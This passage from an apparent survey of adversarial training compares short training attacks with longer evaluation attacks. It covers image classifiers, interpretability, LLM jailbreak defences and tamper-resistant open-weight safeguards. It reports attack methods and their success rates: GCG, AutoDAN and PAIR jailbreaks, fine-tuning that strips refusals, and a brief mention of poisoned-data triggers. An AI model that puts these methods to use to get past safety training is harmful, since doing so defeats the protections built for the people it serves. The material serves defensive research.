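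Croce and Hein reply that AutoAttack is a minimum test for new defences, not the ultimate attack, so it doesn't compete with adaptive attacks. It would have corrected nearly all the published figures they checked. The benchmark paper *RobustBench* (2020) credits its reviewers with making its discussion of standardised and adaptive attacks more balanced.

AutoAttack's fixed settings seem to miss few successful attacks on networks trained with ordinary adversarial training. The attack set of Gowal and colleagues allows more steps, but it measured almost the same robust accuracy: 53.38% against AutoAttack's 53.42% on a network by Rice and colleagues, and 59.47% against 59.53% on the Carmon network. The objections to fixed settings matter most for defences that use randomness, discrete operations or several combined networks. For these defences, low robust accuracy under AutoAttack is informative,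 but high accuracy still needs to be checked with an attack designed for the defence.

### Leading scores and the remaining gap

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) surveyed 186 robust models from RobustBench. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 was a network by Amini and colleagues, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. Those 98 models averaged 53.44% under attack. The CIFAR-10 entries date from 2018 to 2024, so the survey doesn't cover the newest defences.

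Under the same attacks, Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04%, and the best network Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020 scores 65.88%. By this measure, the progress since 2017 is real and not a result of weaker tests. Part of it came from larger networks and extra training data.

Many papers report both PGD and AutoAttack accuracy, and the gap between the two varies too much to estimate one from the other. For the best network that Gowal and colleagues trained without extra data, accuracy was 58.22% under 40 steps of PGD and 57.20% under AutoAttack, a gap of about one point. For FGSM-PGK, the recent one-step method described earlier, the gap between 50 steps of PGD and AutoAttack was more than six points.

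## Language models and interpretability

Researchers also train language models against short attacks and test them against longer ones. The attack may remove internal parts of the model, shift the numbers that represent words, or retrain the model's weights. In each case a shorter training attack saves computation, but an attack step is not always the same operation as in an attack on an image classifier.

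### Removing parts of a language model

Interpretability research studies how a trained network computes its answers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into simpler parts that can be studied one by one. It divides 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 ended up in use.

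For each position in a text, a second network estimates how important each part is, as a number g between 0 and 1. On average, 205 parts have an importance above zero. If a part is unimportant, removing it should leave the model's output almost unchanged. So should removing half of it, or removing it along with any combination of other unimportant parts. The method therefore multiplies each part by

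$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where the attack may choose any removal value r from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 always stays whole. A part with g = 0 can be anywhere between fully removed and fully present.

The attack searches for the removal values that most change the model's predictions. KL divergence measures this change, and is zero when each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) has the same probability under the original and altered models. This search is an inner maximisation like the one for images, but over removal values instead of pixel changes.

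### Three steps in training and a fresh start in evaluation

During training, Bushnaq and colleagues keep one set of removal values across batches and update it three times per batch, or 1.2 million times over 400,000 batches. Their step size is about 0.01, so three updates move a value by only about 0.03, and moving it from 0 to 1 takes around 33 batches. Most of the attack's strength must therefore come from carrying the values over, much as in the image methods that reuse perturbations. Each new batch contains different texts, so the values carried into it come from attacks on other inputs, as in free adversarial training.

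For evaluation, the attack starts afresh on every batch and takes more steps. The researchers explain that carrying values over from one batch to the next takes less compute but is "not principled", because training might trap the attack at a local peak of the loss. The adversarial loss would then be useless as a measure of robustness.

The training attack uses separate removal values for each place in the batch and each position in the text. The evaluation attack takes more steps, but it uses the same removal values for all texts in a batch, so it can't tailor them to a single text.

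The table shows the divergence on 128 evaluation texts of 512 tokens each.

| Evaluation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Random removals gave a divergence of about 0.24. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most about 10.8, so after 160 steps the altered model is far worse than uniform guessing.

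The curve does not level off. Bushnaq and colleagues advise reducing the step size as the number of steps grows, so that their product stays at about 2, or twice the width of the allowed range. If they followed this rule here, the longer attacks searched in smaller steps but could not reach any farther.

### When more steps make the test too strict

An image classifier that failed this badly under a longer attack would not be robust. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than they got, but argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. Parts of a model that aren't in use still add a little noise to its output, and an unrestricted attack can align that noise so that it accumulates.

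Suppose 1,000 unused parts each push an output up or down by 1, at random. Most of the pushes cancel, leaving a total push of typically around 32, up or down. If the attack removes every part that pushes down, about 500 remain and the total becomes about 500 up, although no single part mattered much.

The evaluation makes all texts in a batch share their removal values because noise that lines up on one text probably won't line up on the others. The researchers suggest requiring robustness to the removals that people would realistically make when studying or editing a model, but they have no firm rule for how many attack steps that implies. The limit on steps therefore helps define a fair attack, whereas in image tests the perturbation budget does that and limiting the steps only saves computation. The experiment doesn't show whether the collapse after 80 steps comes from lined-up noise or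 from real faults in how the method divided the weights.

Adversarial training helped. In a control run without the adversarial loss, the altered model predicted text less well, especially when removal values were close to zero and unimportant parts were almost entirely gone. The researchers did not compare different numbers of training steps, so it is unclear how much using more than three would help. They expect deeper models to need more steps.

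### Perturbing embeddings instead of text

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wordings that get around the refusal. An attack can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel, so it has to try many replacements, which takes a lot of computation.

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an attack can change those numbers by small amounts. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained models against ten attack steps on the embeddings, with a limit on how far each embedding could move. The steps are chosen to make a particular harmful answer more likely. Training then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely when the model receives the altered embeddings.

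An earlier method, R2D2, used only five steps per training example, but it searched through actual text with an attack called GCG. GCG scored 512 candidate texts at each step, so one example took 2,570 forward and backward passes. The ten embedding steps took 20 passes per example, less than a hundredth of the computation, despite being twice as many steps.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models mainly with attacks on text. The table shows how often three of these attacks got a harmful answer to 40 harmful requests. CAT and CAPO are two versions of the training method. CAT adds ordinary conversations to keep the model useful, while CAPO uses a different loss and doesn't need these conversations.

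| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |

Training on embeddings greatly reduced GCG's success on all three models. The same fine-tuning without an attack lowered it by only 2.5 points on Gemma, so the improvement came from including the attack. But PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, still succeeded on 31 of 40 requests to the trained Mistral model.

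Comparing the ten training steps with the length of these tests makes little sense, because a GCG step evaluates hundreds of texts and PAIR takes no gradient steps. Mistral's results under GCG and PAIR differ because the attacks work differently, and ten more embedding steps in training might not have changed that.

A model can also resist attacks by refusing everything. Phi-3-Mini answered 97.5% of a set of harmless requests before adversarial training, 65% after training with CAT, and 90% after training with CAPO. Image classifiers similarly lose accuracy on clean images when they are adversarially trained.

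### Like-for-like tests and one-step training

Xhonneux and colleagues also attacked the embeddings of their trained models directly. These models resisted better than the originals when perturbations stayed within the limit used in training. Without that limit, the attack broke every model, as it should when gradients are usable. This rules out severe gradient masking, but not milder forms.

They report a correlation of 0.99 between loss under embedding attacks and loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks, which need less compute, could replace GCG. A correlation this strong would give the p-value of 0.0075 with just four data points, so the evidence is weak. The Mistral result also shows that a model can do well against GCG and badly against another text attack.

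Cutting the training attack from ten steps to one worked surprisingly well. With CAPO on Gemma, one-step training lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, and ten-step training lowered it by 52.5. The gap is four requests out of 40, which could easily be chance. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 2.5 points with one step and 1.4 with ten. However, the one-step model was tested only against GCG, and not against a multi-step attack on the embeddings, which would be the closest equivalent of the test that reveals catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers.

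### Later work on embeddings and hidden layers

Casper and colleagues' latent adversarial training perturbs a model's hidden-layer activations instead of its embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues report that it sometimes made a model more likely to stop responding to triggers planted by poisoned training data. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, from July 2026, treats embedding and hidden-layer perturbations as versions of one approach that takes much less compute than searching for adversarial text.

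Newer methods mostly change the kind of attack or the loss. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding attacks with some text attacks during training. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this takes about as long as CAT and CAPO.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) examines why training on embedding perturbations protects against text attacks. For a simplified model, it derives a bound on the error under text attacks, and the bound falls as the embedding budget used in training grows. In this theory, the protection depends on the size of the perturbation, not the number of steps used to find it.

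Another result concerns short training attacks and long test attacks, but it measures their length in words, not steps. Some text attacks append a suffix to the request. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* summarises 2025 work by Fu and colleagues, who found that training on suffixes of one length protects against quadratically longer ones. Defending against suffixes four times as long would therefore require training suffixes only about twice as long. A longer suffix gives the attacker more text to control, so lengthening it is closer to increasing the perturbation budget than to adding attack steps.

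### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone fine-tune the model, that is, continue training it on new data. A few such updates can remove a model's refusals. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build safeguards that survive this. Their method, TAR, applies an ordinary safeguard first and then repeats these steps:

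1. Start from the current weights and simulate an attacker who fine-tunes them for 64 steps.
2. Measure, at points along the way, how well the safeguard has held up.
3. Return to the weights from before the simulated attack, and update them so that the safeguard would have held up better.
4. In the same update, keep the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\, L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

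where L_TR is high when the safeguard has failed, L_retain is high when the model has lost useful abilities, and the two λ values set their relative weight.

An attack step here is a fine-tuning update to the model's weights. No perturbation budget limits how far the weights can move, so more steps let the attacker change the model more as well as search more thoroughly. A claim that a model resists 500 steps is therefore partly a claim about how much computation an attacker needs. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that attackers won't use a large fraction of the computation that went into training the original model, since they could then train their own.

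The training attack is short, again mainly to save computation. TAR updates the safeguarded model 750 times and simulates 64 fine-tuning steps for each update, for a total of 48,000 steps on a model with eight billion parameters. Simulating 500 steps per update would bring the total to 375,000. TAR also saves computation by treating each 64-step run as many attacks of different lengths.

As in image training, the update treats the attacker's change as a constant. Danskin's theorem can't justify this here, because the attacker and defender optimise different losses. When Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained the defender to raise the attacker's own loss, the model learned to raise it only for the first few simulated steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They solved this by making the model's predictions on hazardous text as uncertain as possible, which eventually worked at every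 simulated step.

### How TAR fared in longer tests

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, mostly 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. A successful safeguard keeps accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. RMU is an earlier method for removing knowledge.

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | RMU after attack |
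|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

On average, the protection held against test attacks almost eight times as long as those simulated in training. It lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 points.

The researchers also trained models against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps. Longer simulated attacks kept the attacker's loss higher and for longer. They chose 64 steps as a compromise between robustness and compute. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, using more than about ten training steps helped little.

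In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined such safeguards and found that TAR's resistance to 1,000 fine-tuning steps depended on the order of the attacker's data. They urged researchers to limit their claims to well-defined, carefully tested threats. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the dependence on data order and traced it to a software library that had ignored their random seeds, so the tests had reused data orders from training. After the fix, TAR still held for 500 steps across different orders, but results varied beyond that.

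The kind of attack used in training mattered as well as its length. After one two-stage fine-tuning attack, a model trained with an early version of TAR had a biosecurity accuracy of 58.7%. Adding a 64-step version of that attack to training lowered the accuracy to 29.7%, even though the test attacks ran for 500 steps.

### Newer re-tests of tamper resistance

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering in *TamperBench*. They tried 40 settings for each model-attack pair and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. Every model reached at least 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, including one with latent adversarial training.

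TAR lowered the worst rating by 0.12. However, the TAR model scored 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected model. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, the average rating under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and didn't improve on the other two.

These results measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, while the table above measures whether it has lost hazardous knowledge, so the two don't contradict each other. TAR's effect on refusals was modest in the original tests too. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary one.

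Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker fine-tuning attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, and tuned two defences against it. One, a version of TAR, lowered the rating on one model from 0.39 to 0.22. The other, Booster, lowered it on another model from 0.56 to 0.07. The rating was at least 0.82 for both defences on every model under the full-strength attack. The two attacks differed in data as well as length, so the extra steps may explain only part of the change.

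A 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, found a similar gap across the field. Developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by other researchers show resistance to only several hundred.

Counting fine-tuning steps also misses attacks that leave the weights unchanged. The first released version of TAR was vulnerable to such attacks because the data meant to preserve the model's useful abilities accidentally included hazardous material. After Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and retrained the model, the weakness no longer appeared.
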